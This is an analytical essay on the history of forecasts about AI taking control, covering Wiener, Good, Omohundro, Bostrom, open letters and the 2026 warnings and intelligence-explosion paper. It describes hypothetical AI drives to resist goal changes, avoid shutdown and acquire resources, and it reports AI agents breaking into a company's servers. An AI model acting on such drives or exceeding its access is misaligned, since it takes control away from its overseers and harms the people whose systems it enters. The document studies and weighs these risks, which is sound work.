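Nearly all of this was about whether a machine can think. Trethowan came closest to discussing control, with a remark about guarding against hostile machines. A panel discussed each guest's talk on the Manchester programme, so Turing probably got some reply to his remark about control, but a studio conversation leaves far less of a record than an article. In Britain around 1950, people disputed whether machines could think but did not examine the forecast that machines would take control.

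Later readers disagree about whether Turing was serious. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers in 2004, dismissed these passages as "comic-strip stuff". Gonçalves thinks that Turing used irony to get people to consider things he believed, and that he hoped intelligent machines would take power away from intellectuals who abused it. If Gonçalves is right, people who now quote the remark as a warning have mistaken its tone, because Turing was partly looking forward to what he predicted.

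### Wiener's warning and Samuel's answer

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, warned about machines that learn and explained how they could cause harm. Such a machine can find strategies its makers did not foresee, and it works so much faster than they do that they may understand what it is doing only after it has finished. It pursues whatever purpose they put into it, which may be only "a colorful imitation" of the one they had in mind. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt from unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production. He also imagined a machine that learns to fight a push-button war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game don't match what the country wants, the machine may choose a policy that wins on points but destroys the country.

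His evidence was a checkers program that, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the man who wrote it. He gave no date or probability, and he expected the brain to stay ahead of the machine at some level for a long time. He also complained that many people dismissed the danger because they believed nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in.

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who wrote the best-known checkers programs, replied to Wiener in *Science* four months after Wiener's article appeared there. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reprints the passage in which he wrote that "a machine is not a genie". He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intention it seems to have is either the programmer's own or a subsidiary one that follows from the programmer's rules.

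Wiener and Samuel differed more in tone than in substance. Samuel's reply doesn't refute Wiener's example of the bottle factory, because the factory has no will either and ruins its owner by doing what he specified. They did disagree about whether people would keep up with machines. Samuel argued that people would stay ahead because nobody can instruct a machine in being intelligent without understanding intelligence better than the machine does. He allowed one exception, a machine as complex as the brain, which might act independently. Burck (1964) reported in *Will the computer outwit man?*, written for *Fortune* magazine, that Samuel put the chance of building a reasonable copy of the brain at about the chance that every American would have a heart attack on the same night. In a commentary from around 1981, *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel was still writing of Wiener's "obsession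 with the dangers of automation".

David Johnson, of the University of Washington, and the psychologist Arthur Kobler also warned, in *Science*, that people would hand moral decisions to computers and that military systems would react too fast for the officers nominally in charge. According to Burck, some computer specialists complained that the pair must think computer owners "vastly stupid". Wiener repeated his warning to a general audience in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a U.S. News & World Report interview, where he blamed the danger on intellectual laziness.

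The few people who wrote about Wiener's forecast disputed it. Computer researchers as a group probably never examined it, although the climate abstracts show that people can hold firm opinions without stating them in print.

### Sorting predictions, and the Dartmouth proposal

Turing, Wiener and Samuel were making different sorts of claim on different sorts of ground, and it helps to have a way of labelling them. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, sort predictions first by type:

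- Timelines and outcomes give a date for a milestone, such as a machine passing Turing's test by 2000.
- Scenarios are conditional: if someone builds a cheap, easily copied human-level AI, mass unemployment will follow.
- Plans claim that a particular course of action will reach a particular goal, for example that scanning and simulating a human brain will produce AI.
- Issues and metastatements are claims about an approach to AI or about the whole field, including claims that something is impossible.

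They then sort predictions by type of argument. Causal models are used to work forward from causes, as in physics. Non-causal models are used to extend a trend without knowing what drives it, as with Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. The outside view is the assumption that a case will turn out like similar past cases. The other types are philosophical argument, expert judgement and non-expert judgement. Most real predictions mix several of the six types.

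How much weight an expert's prediction deserves depends partly on the kind of argument behind it. Armstrong and colleagues use a list of conditions from the psychologist James Shanteau, who found that experts judge well on repeated tasks with feedback and badly on unique tasks without it. Forecasters of human-level AI get almost no feedback, so a prediction that depends on judgement is weaker than one broken into parts, even if the forecaster is eminent.

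Their first case is the proposal for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon wrote it in 1955. They conjectured that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They thought ten men could make a significant advance in two months on at least one of several problems, including language, forming concepts and machines that improve themselves.

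Armstrong and colleagues class the 1955 Dartmouth proposal as a plan resting on expert judgement, with an unstated outside view behind it. The organisers were used to building a simple model of a complicated problem and refining it, and intelligence looked like another such problem. Computers already did long calculations that had once taken very clever people, so there was little reason to suspect that ordinary English would be harder. But the IBM 701, which Rochester had designed, had a memory of only 73,728 bits, and expecting intelligence from machines of that size meant assuming that most of what the brain does is unnecessary for intelligence. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the proposal was the most credible estimate available in 1955 but turned out very wrong, since nobody had finished any of the listed tasks by 2014.

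The Dartmouth organisers promised a "significant advance" on "one or more" problems, which is vague enough that a generous reader could say they got one. A commenter on *AI prediction case study 1* (2013), a blog version of the analysis, suggested treating the proposal as a project estimate, and people who write those tend to fit the work to the money and time available. Gonçalves notes that McCarthy was looking for a patron, and the Rockefeller Foundation granted a little more than half of what the organisers had asked for. The four men had chosen to write together, so they naturally agreed with one another. There was no field of AI yet to hold any other opinion, so the forecast went unexamined outside their circle.

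### What the founders promised

When Burck toured the field in 1964, its most optimistic researchers were Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology. In 1957 Simon had predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover an important new mathematical theorem and write music of aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them. In 1964 he told Burck that he stood by all four predictions. Minsky expected computers to be smarter than people in many ways within thirty years. He thought that they might hold a reasonable conversation within ten years, or five if researchers worked hard, and perhaps never if researchers loafed.

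Despite these quotations, Burck found that AI researchers in the 1960s did not agree that human-level machines were near. Researchers, he wrote, "disagree widely and acrimoniously" about what they expected to do and even about what they had already done. Some thought that no machine would ever form concepts as people do, others thought the problem would soon be solved, and moderates fell in between. The psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had worked with AI researchers at M.I.T., argued that human thought grows over a lifetime, can't be separated from emotion and serves many motives at once, and that no existing or proposed program had any of these features.

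Forecasters disagreed about chess. Simon expected a computer to be world champion by 1967. Wiener reported in 1960 that friends working on the problem expected machines to play at master level in 10 to 25 years. That contradicted Simon's forecast, because it meant machines would reach a much lower standard in 1970 at the earliest. Observers also disagreed about how well machines already played. Wiener credited them with a respectable amateur game in 1960, but Burck reported four years later that no program was much better than an advanced novice.

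Forecasters who were optimistic about what machines would be able to do seldom expressed alarm about harm. Samuel expected that in about twenty years businessmen would discuss tasks with computers almost as they did with employees, and he scoffed at the idea of machines with a will of their own. Simon looked forward to machines that could generalise from experience and solve problems too ill-structured for people.

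In a 1965 article, I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

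Unlike Turing's and Wiener's forecasts, Good's 1965 forecast included an event, a date, a probability and a reason. It failed, but AI researchers published very little for or against it at the time, so it is best described as unexamined. Good's article opened by claiming that the survival of humanity depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so it was not mainly a warning. According to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good wrote in 1998 that he suspected the word "survival" should now be "extinction". Readers who know only that later remark may mistake the 1965 article for a warning.

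### Rejection from outside

In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field in *Alchemy and AI*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked largely for the American military. Armstrong and colleagues class the paper as a metastatement that relies on the outside view, philosophical argument and a non-expert's judgement. Dreyfus saw a repeating cycle of early success, lofty claims, unexpected difficulties and disappointment. He thought programs made of explicit rules would stall because human language is ambiguous and depends on context, and because people recognise objects by processes they aren't conscious of. He also suggested that digital computers in general might be near their limit.

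AI researchers replied angrily. Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at M.I.T., wrote a long rebuttal in 1968 subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies". Armstrong and colleagues judge that Dreyfus was right about the coming disappointment, and for good reasons, but wrong about the limit. They add that a sensible reader in 1965 would still have trusted the founders over him, because he was an outsider who contradicted the real experts. Burck's account weakens that last point, since some of those experts shared Dreyfus's doubts the year before he published them.

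Readers of the 2013 blog version, *AI prediction case study 2*, argued about how much credit Dreyfus deserves. One called him a "professional naysayer" who would have given the same answer to any question about what machines would do. The reader pointed out that a classifier that always gives the more common answer also scores well, but nobody learns anything from it. Stuart Armstrong replied that Dreyfus had given specific reasons for his view.

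In Britain, the Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked Sir James Lighthill, a well-known applied mathematician who specialized in fluid flow, for an opinion on AI. He divided the field into advanced automation, computer models of the brain and nervous system, and a middle category, mainly building robots, meant to connect the two. He respected the work on automation and on the brain but thought the middle category had failed. Its methods worked on toy problems but broke down on real ones, because the number of possibilities to search grows explosively with the size of the problem. Scientists had written to him predicting machines more intelligent than people by 2000, and he advised the Council to compare such predictions with the results of earlier ones.

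The Council published Lighthill's report in 1973 together with several replies, so the dispute over it is the best documented of the period. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland defended the middle category as basic research. Michie, whose robotics work in Edinburgh the report threatened most, rejected Lighthill's verdict. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a chemist who had turned to the study of the mind, thought the work was valuable mainly for explaining human thought and proposed calling it "cognitive science". Lighthill then debated Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory on BBC television. In a review the next year, McCarthy objected that Lighthill had left out what most AI researchers thought they were studying, which was problem-solving itself, independent of its applications and of how brains do it. But he conceded that many of his colleagues published programs that did something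 new without explaining any principle behind them.

British universities got little money for AI over the following decade, but the Council's decision isn't evidence that experts had agreed with Lighthill. The forecast that machines would match people within a generation was disputed when he wrote. It can look close to settled, as true or as false, depending on whether one counts only Simon, Minsky and their allies or only Dreyfus, Lighthill and the philosophers. Among AI researchers as a whole it was disputed too, if Burck's description still held in 1973. The argument was hardly about harm, because machines that stayed unintelligent would be nothing to fear and most of the optimists expected to welcome intelligent ones.

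### Drives, and a sceptical panel

By 2008 the positions had almost reversed. People at the edge of the field expected superhuman machines, while its leading researchers doubted they would come. That year Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, published *The Basic AI Drives* in the proceedings of a small conference on general AI. His example is a superintelligent computer whose only goal is to play good chess. It would have reason to improve itself, resist changes to its goal, avoid being switched off and acquire resources, because each of these would help it play better chess, even if no programmer had given it those drives. The argument is an early version of instrumental convergence.

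Armstrong and colleagues classify Omohundro's thesis about AI drives as a metastatement about AI systems in general, supported by philosophical argument and expert judgement. They also detect an outside view, because he groups together all agents that maximise some quantity and expects them to behave alike. They regard the weak version of the thesis, that an AI could develop such drives, as nearly certain. They find that the strong version, that an AI very probably would, requires several assumptions he didn't defend.

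One assumption concerns rationality. An agent maximises expected utility if it gives every outcome a numerical value and always picks the action with the highest average value, weighting each outcome by its probability. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern implies that others can exploit an agent whose choices don't fit this pattern. For example, if an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, a trader can keep charging it a penny for each swap until its money runs out. Omohundro inferred that an advanced AI would turn itself into a maximiser to avoid such losses. Armstrong and colleagues reply that an agent might lose very little this way in practice, as people do, and might think it riskier to rebuild its own motives than to accept the losses. They also use humans as a counterexample, since plenty of people don't try to become more rational or more powerful.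 For Omohundro to be right, either superintelligent machines would have to differ from these people in their motives, or the same people would have to develop the drives if made superintelligent. Omohundro offered no evidence for either. Finally, a drive to gain power is dangerous only if it is strong enough to override everything else, which is plausible for a machine with a very simple goal and less so for others.

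Few mainstream AI researchers answered in print. Armstrong and colleagues describe an informal exchange at conferences and online, in which critics proposed easy ways to remove the danger and defenders found a flaw in each one. They count this as modest evidence for the thesis, but it is weaker than they suggest. They acknowledge help from the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so they weren't neutral judges of who won. Even if the thesis were false, one would also expect bad objections from people thinking about a subject for the first time, as Gowers was in his conversation with Yudkowsky. The field at large had not examined Omohundro's strong claim.

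In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), brought together about two dozen leading researchers to discuss the long-term future of AI. They met at Asilomar in California in February 2009 and published a short report that August. They were sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a coming "singularity" and any large-scale loss of control, and they thought the public and futurists dwelt too much on radical outcomes. But they wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, and some of them wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion".

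Horvitz's panel was the first body of prominent AI researchers to formally consider Good's idea, more than forty years after his article. Its report is good evidence that scepticism was respectable and common among leading AI researchers. It is weaker evidence of how common, because Horvitz chose the members, they reached their view in discussion, and they gave no probabilities. A member who put the chance of disaster at 5% could have signed the report as readily as one who put it at zero. The panel also called for research on verification, which would make little sense if every member had thought the chance was zero.

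### Bostrom's book and its reviewers

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, that instrumental convergence makes many of those goals dangerous, and that the first system to pull far ahead might gain enough power to shape the future alone. He concluded that an existential catastrophe is plausibly the default outcome unless people work out beforehand how to control such a system. Nearly every step in the argument is conditional, and Bostrom warned in the preface that many of his points were "probably wrong".

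AI researchers disagreed about Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, praised the book and thought the issue might be the most important humanity had ever faced. *The Economist*'s reviewer thought the arrival of a second intelligent species deserved hard thought even if it seemed remote. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed the book critically in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. He doubted that greater intelligence would bring anything like the power Bostrom described, and he thought it would be fairly easy to give a machine adequate ethics. He suggested listing admirable people who are now dead and forbidding the machine to do anything they would have seriously objected to. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in November 2014 that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI at any time in the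 next few hundred years.

Brooks's point about timing contradicts many of the book's admirers. His word "malevolent" doesn't apply to Bostrom's machine, which needs no ill will to cause harm. Samuel's remark about a genie likewise failed to answer Wiener. Davis addressed Bostrom's argument directly. With Russell on one side and Davis and Brooks on the other, AI researchers who had studied the forecast of harm had finally begun to dispute it. The reviews can't show how many of their colleagues had read the book.

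### What the documents leave out

Written sources can refute sweeping claims. Wiener's article shows that "nobody saw it coming" is false, and Samuel's reply shows that experts did not all agree with Wiener. Neither shows what share of experts held each view. Even the set of predictions that Armstrong and colleagues use is small. Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute searched the online literature and found 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave a timeline. The predicted dates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26 years for experts and 27 for everyone else, excluding the few beyond 2100. Over a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. People who published predictions therefore disagreed about timing throughout the period, but they were a self-selected group. Armstrong and colleagues note some evidence,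 from Michie's poll alone, that experts who publish forecasts hold different views from the rest of their field.

Later writers distort the record further by choosing which remarks to remember, which makes one person's view look typical of an era. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, traces the "true origin" of the extinction warning to a 1983 essay by the science-fiction author Vernor Vinge, though he also discusses Good's 1965 article. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* gives Wiener that label. Turing and Wiener both pointed back to the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler.

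Burck listed three fears that people had about computers in 1964. The one that worried newspaper columnists was mass unemployment. The others were that machines would make most people feel inferior, and that people would let machines make decisions they ought to make themselves.

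## What open letters, public warnings and official reports show

From 2015 onwards, people who worried about AI collected signatures on open letters. The main fault of the earlier record was that a few authors wrote while most of their colleagues kept silent. A signed letter shows that hundreds or thousands of people accepted the same words, but not how large each of them thought the risk was. Of the ten imaginary experts whose estimates of the chance of extinction ran from 0% to 90%, nine could sign a sentence saying that the risk deserves attention, and a reader of the list couldn't tell the expert who estimated 0.1% from the one who estimated 90%.

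Organisers of open letters also seldom publish how many people they asked to sign, how many refused or why. So even a thousand names can't establish whether a forecast is settled, disputed or unexamined in a field, only what the signatories were willing to endorse at the time.

### Four letters, 2015 to 2025

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking for more research on making AI robust and beneficial. Its central demand was that AI systems must do what people want. More than 8,000 people signed, among them Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun. Signing did not imply a fear of extinction. LeCun could sign while still thinking that outcome very unlikely, because almost no one in the field objected to the letter's central demand.

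The institute's March 2023 letter was far more demanding. Its signers called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Russell and Musk.

People's reasons for not signing the letter calling for a six-month pause in training large AI models are more informative than the number of signatures. LeCun rejected the letter's premise. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, who had earlier written a critique of language models together, replied that the letter focused on imaginary future minds while companies were already exploiting workers, taking data and concentrating power. Eliezer Yudkowsky refused because he thought six months was far too short and wanted large training runs stopped everywhere, indefinitely. Geoffrey Hinton told *The New York Times*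 that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had left his job there. Counting all non-signers as sceptics would put LeCun, Yudkowsky and Hinton in the same group. Early copies of the list also named people who had never signed, including LeCun.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, avoided disputes over policy by keeping its statement to 22 words. Its signers agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and named pandemics and nuclear war as comparable risks, according to the text reprinted in Nautilus, an American science magazine. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the heads of the three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

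The 2023 statement calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority, but gives no date, probability or mechanism. Someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could sign it, since even that risk would be worth a great deal of effort to reduce. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it and continued to develop AI. LeCun objected that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, and that it was premature to discuss making it safe before anyone had a basic design for even dog-level AI. His objection conflicts with the statement because it concerns priority. Most of the published debate afterwards was about probability, which the signers had left open.

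In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did Prince Harry, the political strategist Steve Bannon and eventually more than 100,000 others. The heads of the large laboratories did not. Such a broad list is good evidence of public unease but not of expert opinion. Dean Ball, who had advised the White House on AI, complained that the text was too vague to turn into policy.

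The 2025 statement makes scientific consensus the condition for lifting a ban but doesn't explain how to recognise it. The ban might last for generations under Vickers's 95% test, but under the 70% cut-off common in medical panels, it could end while three in ten experts still expected a disaster.

### Pacing the Frontier

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026, about two weeks after AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the servers of the company Hugging Face. Its signers all work for companies building advanced AI. They write that these companies may be close to automating AI research, that there is "a real risk" of AI capabilities advancing faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools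 for deliberately setting the pace of AI development. They don't ask anyone to slow down now and don't mention extinction.

The number of signers rose quickly, from 1,134 on launch day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) to 1,171 in an early copy of the statement and 1,293 before the end of the month (Financial Express, *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’*). Amodei signed, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Altman had not signed when InfoCity's Russian-language report, *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний просят власти США замедлить развитие отрасли* (2026), covered the letter, although he had said on a podcast that developers might have to slow down voluntarily.

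Anthropic, in a post endorsing the statement, welcomed "broad agreement across the field". This is one of the few letters for which somebody has worked out a denominator. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduces a tally by Andrew Trask, who divided the signers at each company by the number of staff it had on LinkedIn:

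| Company | Share who signed | Staff on LinkedIn | Signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google and DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |
| All three | 4% | 26,259 | 1,095 |

Half of these signers worked at Anthropic, which employs about a fifth of the staff. The shares understate agreement among researchers, because the staff figures presumably include lawyers and sales people, and many employees may not have seen the letter or may have feared to sign it. Mowshowitz notes that far more than 4% of the best-known people signed. Even so, the tally supports wide agreement among senior researchers at a few companies on a carefully limited request, not "broad agreement across the field".

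Mowshowitz, who backs the letter, says its drafters separated preparing to slow down from slowing down, avoided the word "pause", and left out the full scale of the danger so that people could sign without endorsing a particular view of the risk. He also concludes from the letter that many employees are "terrified" of what will happen next. That is hard to infer, given the drafting he praises and the signers' own comments. Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and potentially more harmful than helpful, but signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, warned that a bad implementation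 could make things worse. By contrast, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and of coordinating in order to survive.

All of them accepted the same request, as did Ball, who had objected to the 2025 statement and now worked for OpenAI. He wrote that he didn't know whether or when slowing down would be necessary, but that there should be a plan. Chinese critics dismissed the initiative as a "Cold War tactic", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

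### Dissent in print

Sceptics have no equivalent list of names. They have argued separately, in interviews, blog posts and magazines. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) is one of the fullest collections of their arguments, but it was written by their opponents, who sort the arguments by "the type of mistaken thinking involved" and answer each one. They distinguish denialists, who dismiss the danger altogether, from sceptics, who accept that AI can do harm but question how much.

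Many of the sceptics' arguments concern time. They say superintelligence is centuries away, so worrying now is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that safety methods may take longer to develop than the machines, in which case an early start is wise whatever the date. Other sceptics argue that too little is known to begin. The computer scientist Michael Littman compared designing specific safety mechanisms before anyone understands general AI to engineering airbags before anyone has thought of cars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that researchers have already published a good deal of safety work, but this doesn't answer Littman's objection, because it shows only that such research is possible, not that it will apply to the systems that eventually arrive. A third group of sceptics holds that nearer problems deserve the effort, and Ambartsoumean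 and Yampolskiy answer that the same research often helps with both near-term and long-term problems.

The catalogue shows that dissent existed and what form it took. It does not give the number of researchers who held each view, and some of its sources, which are mostly from before 2022, hold up better than others. One sceptic, for example, argued that systems that improve mainly by training on more data are not a route to self-improvement. That argument needs more support now that companies use AI to write most of the code for the next system.

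One of the views the catalogue sets out to answer is that of Rohin Shah, an AI-safety researcher who said in 2019 that there was a 90% chance of things going well by default, which leaves roughly a 10% chance of things going badly. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% made headlines as a warning. The two estimates concern different events and periods, and Hubinger gave only a lower bound, but the label "sceptic" still doesn't imply that someone's probability is tiny.

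Critics who prioritise present harms are even harder to classify. Prospect lists such harms as polluted information, stolen intellectual property, hidden labour behind training data, lost jobs and the power of a few companies, and argues that the real counter-argument to the warnings is about framing rather than numbers. Like Jack Stilgoe's argument about regulation, this objection cannot be counted for or against a figure of 10%.

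### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic prompted statements on social media, several of which included numbers. These were closer to proper forecasts than any of the letters, but they were forecasts of different things.

| Who | Event | When | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI "could kill us all" | By the end of the decade | None given |
| Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills all humans | Within the next decade | Above 10% |
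| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK AI Security Institute | Everyone dies as a result of superintelligence | No date; mostly due to actions in the next few to ten years | About 50% |
| Paul Christiano, AI-safety researcher | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | "In the very near term" | "Meaningful risk" |

Irving's time window covers the decisions that would cause the disaster, and the deaths could come later. He didn't expect his estimate to fall below 10% or rise above 90% before humanity either made it through or didn't. Christiano, as reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), described an event that people might survive. In the BBC interview that Prospect describes, Hinton gave no estimate of his own but called Hubinger's "not unreasonable".

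Forecasts with such short timelines are older than Nautilus suggests when it places Coxon, Hubinger and Irving among the first to make them. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI over its approach to safety, published the scenario *AI 2027* with several co-authors. In one of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone in 2030.

Coxon's most quoted sentence was about the opinions of others, "the people building AI", and Hubinger confirmed that "we really do" believe it. Both were describing what a group of experts believed without having measured it. Their colleagues may well agree, since "could" is a weak claim. But the people who spoke up came largely from safety work, which attracts people who already fear a catastrophe, and many were at Anthropic, so one would expect roughly the same warnings whether or not the wider field had changed its mind.

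A better argument for listening to these researchers is that some seem to have changed their views. Christiano had worked on these dangers for a decade, and he now describes them as near. He has long known the arguments, so something else must have changed his view, perhaps what recent systems have done. That change deserves more weight than the fact that he is worried. But it is still one person's judgement, and outsiders can't inspect most of the evidence behind it. Bender's complaint that reporters trust the industry too readily applies here, although it doesn't include an alternative to Hubinger's estimate.

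### Reports written to record disagreement

Organisers of open letters look for wording that many people will accept, while the International AI Safety Report is meant to describe what researchers know and where they disagree. Governments commissioned it after a summit in Britain in 2023, and Bengio chairs it. Dozens of researchers wrote or advised on the second edition, published in February 2026. They include Hinton and Russell, who have warned of catastrophe, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who think estimates of its probability can't guide policy.

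Bengio and his co-authors write that expert opinion on loss of control varies greatly. Some experts think such scenarios are implausible, while others think they are likely enough to merit attention because the harm would be so severe. Bengio and his co-authors attribute much of the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will behave and how people will deploy them. They judge that present systems lack the capabilities needed for loss of control but are improving in relevant areas. They write that progress to 2030 could plausibly slow or level off (for instance, because of shortages of data or energy), continue at its present rate, or accelerate sharply if AI systems speed up AI research.

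Neither passage puts a probability on the outcome, and the IPCC's rules would require leaving one out when evidence is limited and agreement is low. A description that allows for a plateau, steady growth and an explosion can't turn out wrong, but it gives a minister little help in choosing between them. The text is still better evidence of expert opinion than any letter, because people on opposite sides of the argument contributed to it and it states that they disagree. In February 2026, then, the specialists whom governments chose to consult disagreed about the forecast that humanity will lose control of AI.

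### Twenty-two authors on an intelligence explosion

In late September 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) took up the question that I. J. Good had raised in 1965. The 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio and senior figures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They stress that they speak for themselves and not their employers, according to Qubit's Hungarian report, *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026). LeCun took no part, according to HotNews.ro's Romanian report, *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*. Eric Horvitz, a co-author, organised the 2009 panel of leading researchers that was sceptical of an intelligence explosion.

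The authors agree that an intelligence explosion is a dramatic acceleration, driven by AI, that compresses years of progress into months or less. They agree that AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it, and that an explosion might follow. They also agree that productivity gains so far are too small to set one off. They agree that governments should demand more information from companies, find ways to constrain the process and prepare for its effects.

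They are much less sure whether it would happen. Their central calculation concerns *r*, the returns to research effort. The model assumes that AI systems do all the research, that doubling the quality of the software doubles the research labour a company can run, and that new ideas get harder to find. The growth rate of software quality *A* is then proportional to *A* raised to the power λ − β, where λ measures how much extra labour helps and β measures how fast ideas become harder to find. *r* is λ divided by β. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of quality comes sooner than the last. If it is below 1, progress slows.

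Estimates from three areas of AI research average λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. Progress is then more than ten times as fast as now, so a year's worth at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The five-week figure appeared in headlines, including that of Dong Jing's Chinese article *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*. The uncertainty around it was less widely reported. The 90% intervals for *r* in the three areas run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so two of them include values at which there is no explosion. With β unchanged and *r* at 0.73, each doubling would take about 21% longer than the last. Chan and colleagues add that the estimates may be too high because companies were also adding computing power very fast during the years studied, so some of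 the progress credited to better software may have come from hardware. They also give reasons *r* could be higher, such as improvements made after a model's main training, which most estimates leave out.

Other obstacles could matter more than *r*. If testing a new idea takes more computing power as models grow, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion, and nobody outside the companies knows whether testing does take more. The authors have no direct evidence on how much training runs of three months or longer would slow progress, or on which research tasks will resist automation. They give no probability for an intelligence explosion and mention human extinction only as the most extreme possible result of a loss of control.

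So the 22 authors agree that an explosion is possible and on what to do about it. Their agreement still has some value, because authors employed by competing companies accepted a text that sets out the weaknesses in its own evidence, which no letter does. But 22 people who chose to write together don't represent a field, and neither did the four men who proposed the Dartmouth workshop. Dong reports a 3 October post in which Hinton said that many researchers at the frontier have only recently come to believe an explosion could happen soon. If he is right, those researchers had not examined the forecast or had rejected it until recently, but this is his impression and not a count.

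### A proposal to build consensus

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argues that AI has plenty of research and a good summary of it in the International AI Safety Report, but no process for reaching scientific consensus, which he defines as general agreement among experts based on rigorous evidence accumulated over time. He wants NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, with more than 16,000 attendees in 2024, to create that process. His model is the IPCC, whose authors seek agreement through repeated discussion instead of votes and describe alternative interpretations where they can't agree. He suggests starting with small trials, including a standing working group, a special track for papers, and public debates with surveys of attendees before and after.

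He considers the objection that AI researchers are too divided for any of this to work, and he agrees that they are divided. Some experts claim that AI will replace all human labour by 2027, while others regard it as an important but normal technology. He replies that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently at first and reached agreement only through sustained effort. He argues that people who disagree on fundamentals can still find common ground, such as the need for better measurement, and can agree on how to investigate the questions that divide them. He gives the example of whether companies should release their models openly. Experts differ on how dangerous that is, but most accept that they should measure the marginal risk, meaning the danger a release adds beyond what people could already do.

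The reply works for the topics Bommasani proposes to start with, which are the choice of tests for AI models and the thresholds at which laws should apply to them. It is weaker for forecasts of catastrophe. Climate scientists could measure warming, and their differences narrowed over time. Bommasani notes a criticism that seeking consensus led the IPCC to play down extreme outcomes, and says extreme risks are where AI experts disagree most. A conference that published only what its members agreed on might leave out the forecasts that matter most to the public.

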